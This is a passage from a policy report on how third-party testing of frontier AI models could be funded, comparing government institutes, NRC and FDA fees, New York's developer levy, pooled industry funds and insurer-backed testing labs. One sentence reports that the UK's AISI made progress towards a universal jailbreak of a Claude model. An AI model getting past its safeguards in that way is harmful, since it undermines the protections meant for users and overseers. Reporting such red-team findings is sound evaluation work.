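Governments can also support testing by other organisations. METR lists AISI among its supporters, alongside the foundations that provide most of its income. AISI also funds outside research through open competitions. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, and it belongs to a consortium that is distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

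These grants suit research better than full assessments. The largest Challenge Fund grant, at $268,000, would cover about a quarter of the $1.04 million assessment in the worked budget. A government would have to offer larger sums over a longer period if it wanted evaluators to write hard tasks before a model arrived.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, buys technical help by contract. METR advises it on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks and describes the fee as a small part of its income. Because the office is paying for methods rather than a judgment of one company's model, METR has little to gain from biasing its advice for or against a company. The contract also gives officials access to expertise they would struggle to hire.

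Public grants create a new dependence on government. METR partners with AISI and takes its money, so it would be poorly placed to judge AISI's work. If one government became the main buyer of evaluations, evaluators could start tailoring proposals to its priorities, as they might with a dominant philanthropist.

### Why governments are well placed to test

A public institute has no fee to lose if it criticises a developer. AISI seems to have used this freedom when it reported progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic's own bounty had produced none.

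Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. The UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, an evaluator may need secret information to judge whether a model has described a workable way to make a weapon. Private evaluators could get some of this information through security clearances, but the government would still decide what they saw.

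The third advantage, legal authority, is mostly unused. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and has no statutory power to see a model. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or that a developer will act when AISI disagrees with it about a model's safety. Public funding stops developers from controlling an evaluator's budget, but they can still withhold access, so AISI has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them.

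Elected representatives can question a public institute, though they may have to wait. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months without confirmation of a meeting.

Public testing also has a free-riding problem. British taxpayers pay for tests of models that mostly come from American and Chinese companies, and people everywhere benefit from the results. The United States could rely on Britain's work, which gives Congress less reason to increase CAISI's budget. But Britain's institute can't test an American developer's unreleased model if the developer refuses, so it is a poor substitute for an American institute with legal powers.

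### Low pay and national champions

Government pay makes it hard to recruit evaluators. NIST's 2027 budget request includes two posts titled "Member of Technical Staff", at $143,913 and $169,279 a year. METR advertised an evaluation job with the same title at $286,000 to $503,000. The duties probably differ, but the higher NIST salary is 59% of METR's minimum. Some people will accept less for public service or access to secret information, but others will leave once they have the experience that developers want.

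A government may also want its own AI industry to succeed. DSIT, AISI's parent department, says it set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million in funding. The unit's spending includes stakes in British start-ups. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth but had also taken important steps on national security.

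The government's dealings with American developers create a more immediate conflict of interest for AISI, which tests their models. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy in the same press release that renamed AISI. In October 2026, the Treasury announced that a new AI Biosecurity Lab would receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the £120 million it was giving AISI in the same package. Although the credits don't go to AISI, they give ministers more to lose in a dispute with either company. Ministers may also be reluctant to criticise companies whose AI their own departments buy.

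Personal ties cause similar problems. In September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. ARIA doesn't run AISI, but an AISI official who hopes for a similar job could have a reason to be lenient with developers.

In the United States, the stated aim of marketplace dominance could bias testing, because an official who took it seriously might prefer mild findings about American models and harsh ones about Chinese models. Such findings could still be accurate, but readers would trust them more if AISI had run the same tests and reached the same result.

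### Longer budgets and a basis in law

The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed DSIT's four-year plan, the first multi-year research budget since 2022, for giving researchers greater security. But DSIT describes the figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that isn't producing results. AISI's budget is therefore steadier than an annual grant, but it is not guaranteed.

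In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish CAISI in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a future administration would need Congress's agreement to abolish CAISI. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the $27 million the president had requested for 2027 alone. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress may grant.

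The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget if the centre can't otherwise recruit specialists.

Britain has no equivalent law for AISI. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator, says the government has already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Burnham's principles for AI include having independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies, but the principles don't oblige developers to let the experts in. A legal right of access would make AISI more independent than a larger budget would, because developers could no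 longer respond to criticism by withholding their next model.

A multi-year budget and a founding statute would not necessarily have prevented the American centre's silence. The law would also need to require the centre to publish its findings by a fixed date, with a narrow exception for dangerous details, and to say when it has withheld something. Some regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduce their exposure to annual budget politics by charging the firms they oversee.

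## Fee recovery at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors and collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates. In fiscal year 2026, it has to recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget, or 84%, in fees, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Taxpayers cover most of the rest, which includes international work, homeland security and discounts for small businesses and universities.

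A reactor owner therefore pays its own regulator, much as a factory in Gujarat paid its own auditor. But the owner can't hire a different regulator or bargain over the price. An owner that thinks a bill is wrong has 45 days to dispute it with the commission's chief financial officer. Congress still sets the commission's budget every year, so fees protect the commission from budget politics less than they might seem to.

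### Hourly charges and annual fees

The commission charges a firm by the hour for work specific to that firm, such as reviewing its reactor design or inspecting its plant. These charges should bring in about $188 million in 2026, at a standard rate of $337 an hour. Annual fees on licence holders bring in another $631 million, which pays for work that no single firm requested, such as writing rules and studying how reactor materials degrade.

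To get the hourly rate, the commission divides the cost of its staff and overheads by the hours that its reviewers, inspectors and other direct staff spend on their main work:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours) = $337

About $154 of this pays those employees' salaries and benefits. The rest covers managers, rent, computer systems and other overhead. One full-time reviewer therefore costs about $499,000 a year, and the worked budget assumes $500,000 for an AI evaluator.

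Under this formula, the hourly rate can rise when staff leave. The number of direct staff fell by about 121 between 2025 and 2026, mainly because employees accepted government offers to resign. The rate rose by 6% because overheads barely changed and were spread over fewer hours.

For power reactors, the commission works out the annual fee by subtracting expected hourly charges from the cost of regulating them, making some small adjustments, and dividing the result equally:

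($682.4 million − $158.6 million + $3.8 million) ÷ 95 reactors = $5.554 million

Each operating reactor also owes $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and closed reactors, which brings its total annual fee to $5.879 million.

When hourly charges fall, annual fees rise unless the budget falls too. Expected hourly charges for power reactors dropped by $15.5 million in 2026, partly because the commission had finished a large design review and was renewing licences with fewer staff hours. That drop alone added about $163,000 to each reactor's annual fee.

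### The bill for a design review

Suppose a company wants the commission to certify a new reactor design, so that anyone who later applies to build it can rely on the approval. NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* assume that this takes 90,700 staff hours and $3 million of contractors' work. At the current rate, the bill is

(90,700 hours × $337) + $3 million = $33.6 million

A company with a qualifying advanced design pays $154 an hour, which lowers the bill to $17.0 million. For applications accepted since 1 October 2026, these amounts are also the most the commission can charge, unless the applicant causes substantial delay or extra work. The commission can set a lower limit for a simpler application.

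The limits are based on reviews being much quicker than in the past. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the staff hours for six completed certification reviews, and the table shows what those hours would cost at the current rate.

| Design certification | Staff hours | Cost at $337 an hour, before contractors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assumption behind the new limit | 90,700 | $30.6 million |
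| Shortest past review | 108,000 | $36.4 million |
| Average past review | 179,395 | $60.5 million |
| Longest past review | 257,104 | $86.6 million |

All six past reviews took longer than the new limit allows. If the next one took the average number of hours, the commission could not charge the applicant for about $29.9 million of its work. It has promised not to pass such overruns on to other licence holders, so taxpayers would presumably pay. The commission considers an overrun unlikely because it expects dedicated review teams, clearer guidance and more standardised applications to save time. When it set the limits, it excluded unusual cases, such as reviews in which the applicant had not been reasonably diligent.

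### From a third of the budget to nearly all of it

Annual fees began in 1987, after a 1985 law required the commission to recover 33% of its budget. Congress raised the share to at least 45% for 1988 and 1989. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 then raised it to about 100%, apart from some excluded amounts. A later law lowered the target by two percentage points a year from 2001, until it reached 90% in 2005.

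The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 restored the fee-recovery target of about 100% but excluded more kinds of work. It also capped each reactor's annual fee at the 2015 level plus inflation, now $6.537 million, and required the commission to set schedules for its reviews.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 created a lower hourly rate for advanced reactors. Applicants pay for the reviewers' time, and taxpayers cover $19.4 million of related overheads in 2026. One commenter on the 2026 fee rule urged the commission not to add this cost to existing reactor owners' annual fees.

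In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for fixed deadlines for the commission's decisions, enforced by limits on the fees it can charge. The 2026 fee rule introduced the limits, and the commission plans to set the deadlines, including some of 12 and 18 months, in a later rule. Once the deadlines are set, the commission would stop charging an applicant when a deadline passed, unless the applicant had caused the delay. Under the same order, the commission has also adopted a rule that lets its reviewers build on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

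### Do the fees cause capture?

Critics of fee recovery worry about capture, where a regulator's judgment shifts towards the interests of those it regulates. An agency that depends on an industry's money might avoid upsetting that industry.

The fee formula gives individual firms little of this power. If one reactor closed and the commission's costs stayed the same, the annual fee for each of the other 94 would rise by about $59,000, or 1%. A company that owns 20 reactors pays about $111 million a year, but it can't withhold the money over an inspection report it dislikes. Unlike a paid evaluator, the commission has no contract to lose if it writes a harsh report. It also charges for the hours it works, whatever it decides.

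As a group, though, fee payers have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller commission, because they would receive most of the savings. The commission has requested $892.3 million for 2027, $79 million less than in 2026, with 7% fewer staff, according to the American Nuclear Society article *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. If the amount excluded from fee recovery stayed the same, fee payers would save the whole $79 million. This doesn't show that they caused the cut, which the commission attributes partly to greater efficiency.

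Comments on the 2026 fee rule give some idea of what payers want. Several objected to the size of the commission's budget or asked for more transparency about it. Several also asked the commission to reduce annual fees by using unspent money from earlier years. The NRC refused, saying it would need direction from Congress. It made few changes in response to the comments. A company that wants lower fees therefore has more reason to lobby Congress, which sets the budget and wrote the limit on annual fees.

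Having fewer payers would make this pressure worse. If 15 of the 95 reactors closed and costs didn't fall, the annual fee per reactor would rise to about $6.6 million, slightly above the legal limit. The commission would then have to cut its work or find more public money. The number of reactors is currently growing. The Palisades plant in Michigan has returned to operating status, and two other closed plants may restart.

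Some smaller groups of licence holders already have very few payers. Only one private uranium-recovery firm still pays the commission an annual fee, and its fee rose from $27,700 to $50,300 in a year. Only two of 29 research reactors and similar facilities pay annual fees. In 2026 the commission moved more of that group's costs to taxpayers to keep the two fees fair and stable.

Investigators have accused the commission of being too close to the industry, but the best-known cases don't point to fees as the cause. A House subcommittee published a report titled *NRC Coziness with Industry* in 1987, when fees covered only about a third of the budget. In a later case, the commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a large cavity in its steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded in 2002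 that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, though the commission's chairman disputed this.

The fee recovery target was 96% when the commission made the Davis-Besse decision. But the inspector general was concerned about the weight the commission gave to the owner's finances, not to its own income, and a regulator funded entirely by taxpayers could have made the same mistake.

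Auditors have mostly studied how the commission calculates its fees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called in 2017 for clearer explanations of the calculations. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) assessed whether the latest fee rule had followed the required procedures, not whether fees affect safety decisions.

Researchers could check whether the commission became more or less strict as the recovery target rose and fell. That would be weaker evidence than the bond-rating study, because the target changed for every reactor at once, so there would be no comparison group like Moody's.

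### Slow reviews and new entrants

Others make the opposite complaint, that hourly billing rewards the commission for slow reviews and keeps new companies out. But the commission can't keep the extra money. If it charged a new applicant $10 million more, it would collect about $105,000 less from each operating reactor. So the owners of existing reactors gain when the commission spends longer reviewing a possible competitor's design.

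Hourly billing still gave the commission little financial reason to hurry, and applicants couldn't know their final bill in advance. A start-up may find that uncertainty harder to bear than the expected cost, since it has to persuade investors to pay for a review of unknown length.

The commission's fees are usually a small part of the cost of a new reactor design. NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) explains that the designer's own spending on development and testing made up most of the $800 million that some people, based on a government presentation, had thought was the cost of a reactor licence. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million to prepare its first application. At the commission's current hourly rate, an average past review would cost about 12% of that amount.

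The review of NuScale's second design suggests that a review can be quick even when the applicant pays by the hour. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023 and approved the design in May 2025, and it described the review as ahead of schedule and under budget. The design drew partly on one the commission had already reviewed, which presumably saved time. It also received a standard design approval, which is less final than a certification, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order*. The White House was also pressing the commission to work faster (Camacho 2025, *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*), and that political pressure had nothing to do with who paid for the review.

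The new fee limits could create the opposite problem. Some commenters warned that staff might avoid work that could push fees over a limit, and that applicants might drag out their dealings with the commission. The NRC disagreed, arguing that the limits would encourage staff to find important safety problems early. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, NRC reviewers can't keep the money saved by a hasty review. But their managers will have to answer for overruns, so a reviewer close to the limit may hesitate to ask another difficult question.

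### Drug companies negotiate the FDA's goals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, gives fee payers a more direct say. A 1992 law, which Congress must renew every five years, lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry representatives negotiate the fees and performance goals, such as completing 90% of standard reviews of new drugs within about ten months, then send the package to Congress.

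Companies can influence how long the FDA's reviewers have, but they can't buy an approval with the application fee, because they owe it whatever the agency decides. The FDA also has a strong reason to reach an agreement, since it would lose much of its drug-review budget if the law expired.

Faster reviews help patients when a drug works, but they may also lead to mistakes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. The pattern also concerns deadlines more than fees, since a government could set the same deadlines for a taxpayer-funded agency or charge fees without letting the payers negotiate deadlines.

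Congress and the president set the nuclear commission's deadlines, so fee payers have to lobby for them as other interest groups do. But once the new deadlines take effect, the commission will lose fee income when it finishes late, a more direct financial penalty than the FDA usually faces for missing a goal.

### Fees from a handful of AI developers

An AI regulator could charge developers in the same two ways. Annual fees would pay for work that has to be done before a model arrives, and hourly charges would pay for testing a particular model. In the worked budget for 16-hour tasks, annual fees would cover the $480,000 spent on writing tasks and paying people to attempt them. The developer of the model being tested would pay the remaining $557,600 in hourly charges. New York's charge on AI developers follows a similar principle that the industry should pay for its own oversight.

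Fee recovery depends on a legal requirement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can collect its fees because nobody may run a reactor without its permission. If CAISI or AISI charged for its voluntary tests, a developer could avoid the fee by refusing the test, so charging would discourage testing.

With so few payers, one developer's exit would also raise the others' fees sharply. Suppose an AI regulator had a budget of $100 million and recovered 84% of it from five developers in equal shares. Each would pay $16.8 million a year. If one stopped developing frontier models, the other four would each pay $21 million, an increase of 25%, compared with 1% when a nuclear reactor closes. The regulator might worry about driving a payer out of the market, and so few developers could easily coordinate their lobbying.

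Developers could also easily afford the fees. One with annual revenue of $10 billion would take in $16.8 million in about 15 hours, so it would probably care much more about how quickly the regulator worked and whether it could delay a release than about the fees. The FDA's experience is therefore a more useful warning than the dispute over nuclear fees. Congress could let developers comment on the fees but keep them out of negotiations over testing time and safety standards. It could also fix the budget for several years, so that a developer unhappy with one test couldn't immediately lobby for a smaller regulator.

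Equal shares would be hard on smaller developers. The nuclear commission charges small reactors on a sliding scale based on power output, and limits fees for many small businesses to $1,100 or $5,800 a year for each category of licence. An AI regulator could base its annual fees on revenue or training compute, and exempt developers below a certain size.

Some testing would still need public money. An American or British regulator might have no way to bill foreign developers, such as the Chinese companies whose models CAISI evaluates. If it passed those charges on to the developers it can bill, they could reasonably object to paying for tests of their competitors' models. Congress already excludes some of the nuclear commission's work from fee recovery, and it could do the same for tests of foreign models. The regulator would then depend on annual appropriations to test these models, which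 may include some of the most dangerous ones.

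## Levies and pooled funds paid by the AI industry

Anthropic would rather fund its evaluators through a pool than pay them directly, but says no such pool exists yet. The closest is the AI Safety Fund, a small research fund that developers and philanthropists set up in 2023. In January 2027, New York will start charging large developers a levy to fund a state office that oversees them. Neither the fund nor the levy pays for regular tests of new models, though several recent proposals would.

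### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million, roughly what CAISI may spend in a year.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. The average grant was about $455,000, less than half the cost of the $1.04 million assessment in the worked budget. Most of the projects develop methods or benchmarks rather than assess a particular model. SecureBio, for example, is writing tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.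 The fund also supported SecureBio's earlier Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Developing benchmarks is a sensible use of pooled money because a good benchmark works on every developer's models.

The Meridian Institute first ran the fund as an independent administrator between the developers and the researchers. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over handing out the money. Nothing suggests that this has affected any grant, but it weakens the separation that a pool is supposed to provide. Apollo Research, one of the 11 recipients, has a rule against taking grants from organisations it evaluates. OpenAI, which Apollo evaluates, supplied some of the fund's money, so Apollo presumably treats the fund as a separate organisation.

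The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Unless the contributors add more, the fund can't become a regular source of income for evaluators.

### New York's levy

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large frontier developers pay for it. Under the final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, these developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares by the department" to cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the act.

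"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify in proportion to what. The shares could depend on revenue, computing power or the number of models, or they could be equal. The office can settle this by making rules.

The levy applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

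A developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The financial penalty is much weaker. After a hearing, the office can charge a late payer an amount equal to what it owes. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as recovery of the unpaid assessment, and on that reading, paying late costs a developer little more than paying on time. Failing to file the required disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for any company large enough to owe the levy.

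The office will receive reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report. But the act gives it no explicit power to test models or to choose who does. Developers will therefore pay for state officials to collect and review safety information, but will still choose their own evaluators.

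The office could still make those choices easier to judge. Developers must already publish how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, and the office may consider further reporting requirements. It could plausibly ask developers to report who paid the evaluators and on what terms.

The levy could end if New York's AI law were struck down. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's a possible prime target.

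### Proposals for larger funds

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay evaluators itself. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies inspired the proposal. They began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion. One company's contribution could therefore equal the total raised by the AI Safety Fund.

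This formula raises more money as the industry grows, but it favours developers that rent their computing. Buying a data centre counts as capital spending, whereas renting one is usually a running cost. Two developers could train equally dangerous models and owe very different amounts, unless the fund counted rent as well.

Anthropic (2026) included "pooled funding through a common industry fund" among the options in its June policy framework, but did not design such a fund. It also suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, which factories in Gujarat could do before the experiment.

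In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would initially share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the body's tests could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the leading AI labs would fund the body and that its board would include independent technical experts.

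*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a more detailed version, which would charge the companies that supply computing. They would pass the cost on to their customers. The charge would therefore also cover foreign and open models running on American machines, and the body would depend less on any one developer. A law would set a minimum and a maximum charge as a percentage of computing spending. But several of the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Microsoft, are also developers, so they would still have some influence as payers.

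Thomas wants the body's own staff to do the testing, and he assumes good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. He prefers a private body partly because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will. That concern is understandable given the removals at CAISI.

On 28 September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers could opt in to paying a fee that would fund the system.

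| Proposal | Who pays | Who governs | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | AI companies, perhaps with philanthropists | An independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society | The fund |
| Anthropic's common fund | Developers | Left open | The developer, or a random draw in high-stakes cases |
| Hassabis's standards body | Leading developers | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | The body runs the tests |
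| Thomas's regulator | Computing suppliers | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | Its own staff run the tests |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The federal government | The clearinghouse |

### The fee for overseeing company auditors

Listed companies in the United States have paid a levy of this kind for more than two decades. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its budget for 2025 was about $400 million. Most of the money comes from an annual fee on listed companies, and brokers pay a smaller part. The board divides the companies' part by market value:

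company's fee = total fee × (company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies)

If the total were $350 million and the paying companies were worth $70 trillion altogether, a company worth $1 billion would pay $5,000. Companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing.

The fee is hard to avoid because an auditor must check that a company isn't behind on it before signing a clean opinion on the company's accounts, and a listed company can hardly do without that opinion. The payers have little control over the board, because the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

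Before 2002, the accounting profession paid for its own overseer, the Public Oversight Board. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to review whether big audit firms were following independence rules, and the profession's association refused to pay for the reviews. Under current law, the association cannot withhold funding from today's overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but Congress can cut that funding off. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though that provision did not become law.

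The PCAOB's fee pays for inspecting auditors, while each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The levy therefore adds a check to the client-pays model without replacing it. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, a US government paper on lessons for AI from financial auditing, lists similar oversight boards among its ideas. Such a board could re-examine a sample of the evaluations that developers had bought, at far less cost than funding all of them, but it would not supply evaluations that no developer wanted to buy.

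### Dividing $100 million among five developers

Suppose five developers must together raise $100 million a year, somewhat more than AISI's $81 million. This would pay for 96 of the $1.04 million assessments. The revenue and computing figures below are invented.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of training compute | Equal shares | By revenue | By training compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
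| A | $50 billion | 30% | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| B | $30 billion | 20% | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| C | $15 billion | 25% | $20 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| D | $4 billion | 15% | $20 million | $4 million | $15 million |
| E | $1 billion | 10% | $20 million | $1 million | $10 million |

Developer A does best with equal shares, which save it $30 million compared with a charge based on revenue. Developers C, D and E all do best with the revenue-based charge. If the five developers voted, the revenue-based charge would probably win by three to two, but in a voluntary fund A could threaten to leave unless the others agreed to equal shares.

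Equal shares would take 2% of E's revenue but only 0.04% of A's, while a charge on revenue would take 0.1% of every developer's revenue. For both A and E, a charge on training compute would fall between these two amounts. Training compute is arguably a better guide to how much testing a developer's models need, but developers usually keep their compute figures secret, while auditors already check revenue.

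The definition of revenue also matters. New York counts affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large. Suppose the fund did the same when it set the shares, and C belonged to a company with $400 billion in total revenue, mostly from advertising. Even with no change in the models being trained, C's share would rise from $15 million to about $82 million, and A's would fall from $50 million to about $10 million.

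If A refuses to join and the others don't make up the difference, the fund shrinks to $80 million under equal shares, $70 million under the compute rule and $50 million under the revenue rule. If they do make it up, B's bill under the revenue rule doubles to $60 million, which gives B a good reason to leave as well. If B left too, C's bill would rise from $30 million to $75 million, or 0.5% of its revenue. The rule that charges small developers the least is therefore the most likely to collapse if the largest developer refuses to join.

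A would still benefit from the fund, because it could use any benchmarks the fund published and learn from tests of its rivals' models. The fund could refuse to test A's own models, but then the public would know least about the developer with the most customers. A voluntary fund has no good way to make A pay, but a compulsory levy does if refusing to pay costs more than paying, as being shut out of New York presumably would.

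### Control by the contributors

Developers that fund a testing body may end up controlling it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare industry funding to issuer-paid bond ratings. The comparison only partly fits a compulsory fund, because an unhappy developer could not switch funds the way a bond issuer can switch rating agencies. But developers might all want easier tests and could press for them together. Bak-Coleman's objection to charities funded by AI investors would also apply to a nonprofit fund.

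The usual response is to give independent members most of the seats. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Thomas proposes an independent majority of two or three seats, and would require each new independent member to win support from most industry members and most independent members. This should produce members whom developers respect, but it also lets industry members block anyone they expect to be strict, which seems a serious drawback.

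Nguyen and colleagues would split the money by purpose. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the work of defining what counts as safe, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Developers would then have less say over the pass mark, which matters most to them, but someone else would have to fund the work of setting it every year. Nguyen and colleagues would also put multiyear funding and model access in one agreement, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. Without guaranteed access, a pool could pay for an evaluation that a developer then refused to allow.

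Who assigns evaluators may matter more than who sits on the board. A fund could pick evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, from a list approved by a public body. Even a board friendly to the industry would then have fewer ways to favour it.

### Small funds, competition law and new entrants

The AI Safety Fund's record supports the complaint that voluntary pools stay small. Four leading AI companies and four philanthropic partners raised a little over $10 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its arrangement with Accenture, so the developers evidently had more to give. They may have preferred to spend it where they had more control. A fixed formula, such as 0.05% of capital spending, would help, but a company could still drop out in a bad year. The minimum charge in Thomas's plan would address the problem better because companies would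 be legally required to pay it.

Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that meet to fund tests could also agree to delay their releases or shun a strict evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent nonprofit, with input from civil society as well as industry, would help. It probably would if the developers only sent money and the nonprofit made the decisions. A body in which developers write common rules for releasing models is riskier, and Thomas wants Congress to give it an antitrust exemption limited to safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on national security and industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. Developers that merely pay a compulsory levy face little antitrust risk, because obeying a law isn't an agreement between competitors.

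A levy can also burden new entrants, which established developers may welcome. The usual solution is to exempt developers below a threshold. New York's threshold is $500 million in revenue. Anthropic suggests covering developers that have trained a sufficiently large model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Thomas bases his threshold on training compute alone, so it would include some start-ups. He argues that the cost of taking part would be tiny compared with the cost of training, and that start-ups should have a voice in writing the rules.

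A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but a company that crosses it can face a sudden charge. Suppose New York's office costs $10 million a year, and a newcomer with $501 million in revenue joins the five developers in the example. The newcomer would owe $1.67 million, or 0.33% of its revenue, if the companies split the cost equally, but about $50,000 if they split it in proportion to revenue. The state could reduce the charge further by counting only revenue above $500 million. The newcomer would then pay almost nothing in its first year and more as it grew.

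## Insurers as funders of testing, from Underwriters Laboratories to AI liability cover

An insurer pays when something it covers goes wrong, so it has a financial reason to want accurate tests. American fire insurers backed an electrical testing laboratory in the 1890s, and car insurers still fund crash tests. Some insurers now cover businesses that use AI, but many are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. There is little sign that insurers fund dangerous-capability assessments. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to change this by requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance.

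### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

At the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, 100,000 Edison bulbs lit the Palace of Electricity. According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the building, and local fire insurers asked William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, for help. An insurer that couldn't tell safe wiring from dangerous wiring had to charge the owners of both the same premium or refuse to cover either.

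Merrill stayed in Chicago and opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment and money from two insurers' associations. He signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. The laboratory, later called Underwriters Laboratories (UL), published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903. In 1906 it began labelling products it had tested, partly because Merrill had seen how easily people could sell bogus fire equipment, as UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* explains. The president of the fire insurers' national board was still reporting on the laboratory's growth at the board's annual meeting in 1912, in a speech reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (2011).

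Insurers no longer fund UL. By the late 1990s its funding came from fees paid by the manufacturers whose products it tested, a client-pays arrangement. Weil argues that this arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might harm, so they want a reliable mark. Insurers also treat the mark as a sign that a product is insurable, and electrical codes require certification by UL or a similar body for some products. If UL tested leniently, it would risk losing the trust that makes manufacturers pay for its mark.

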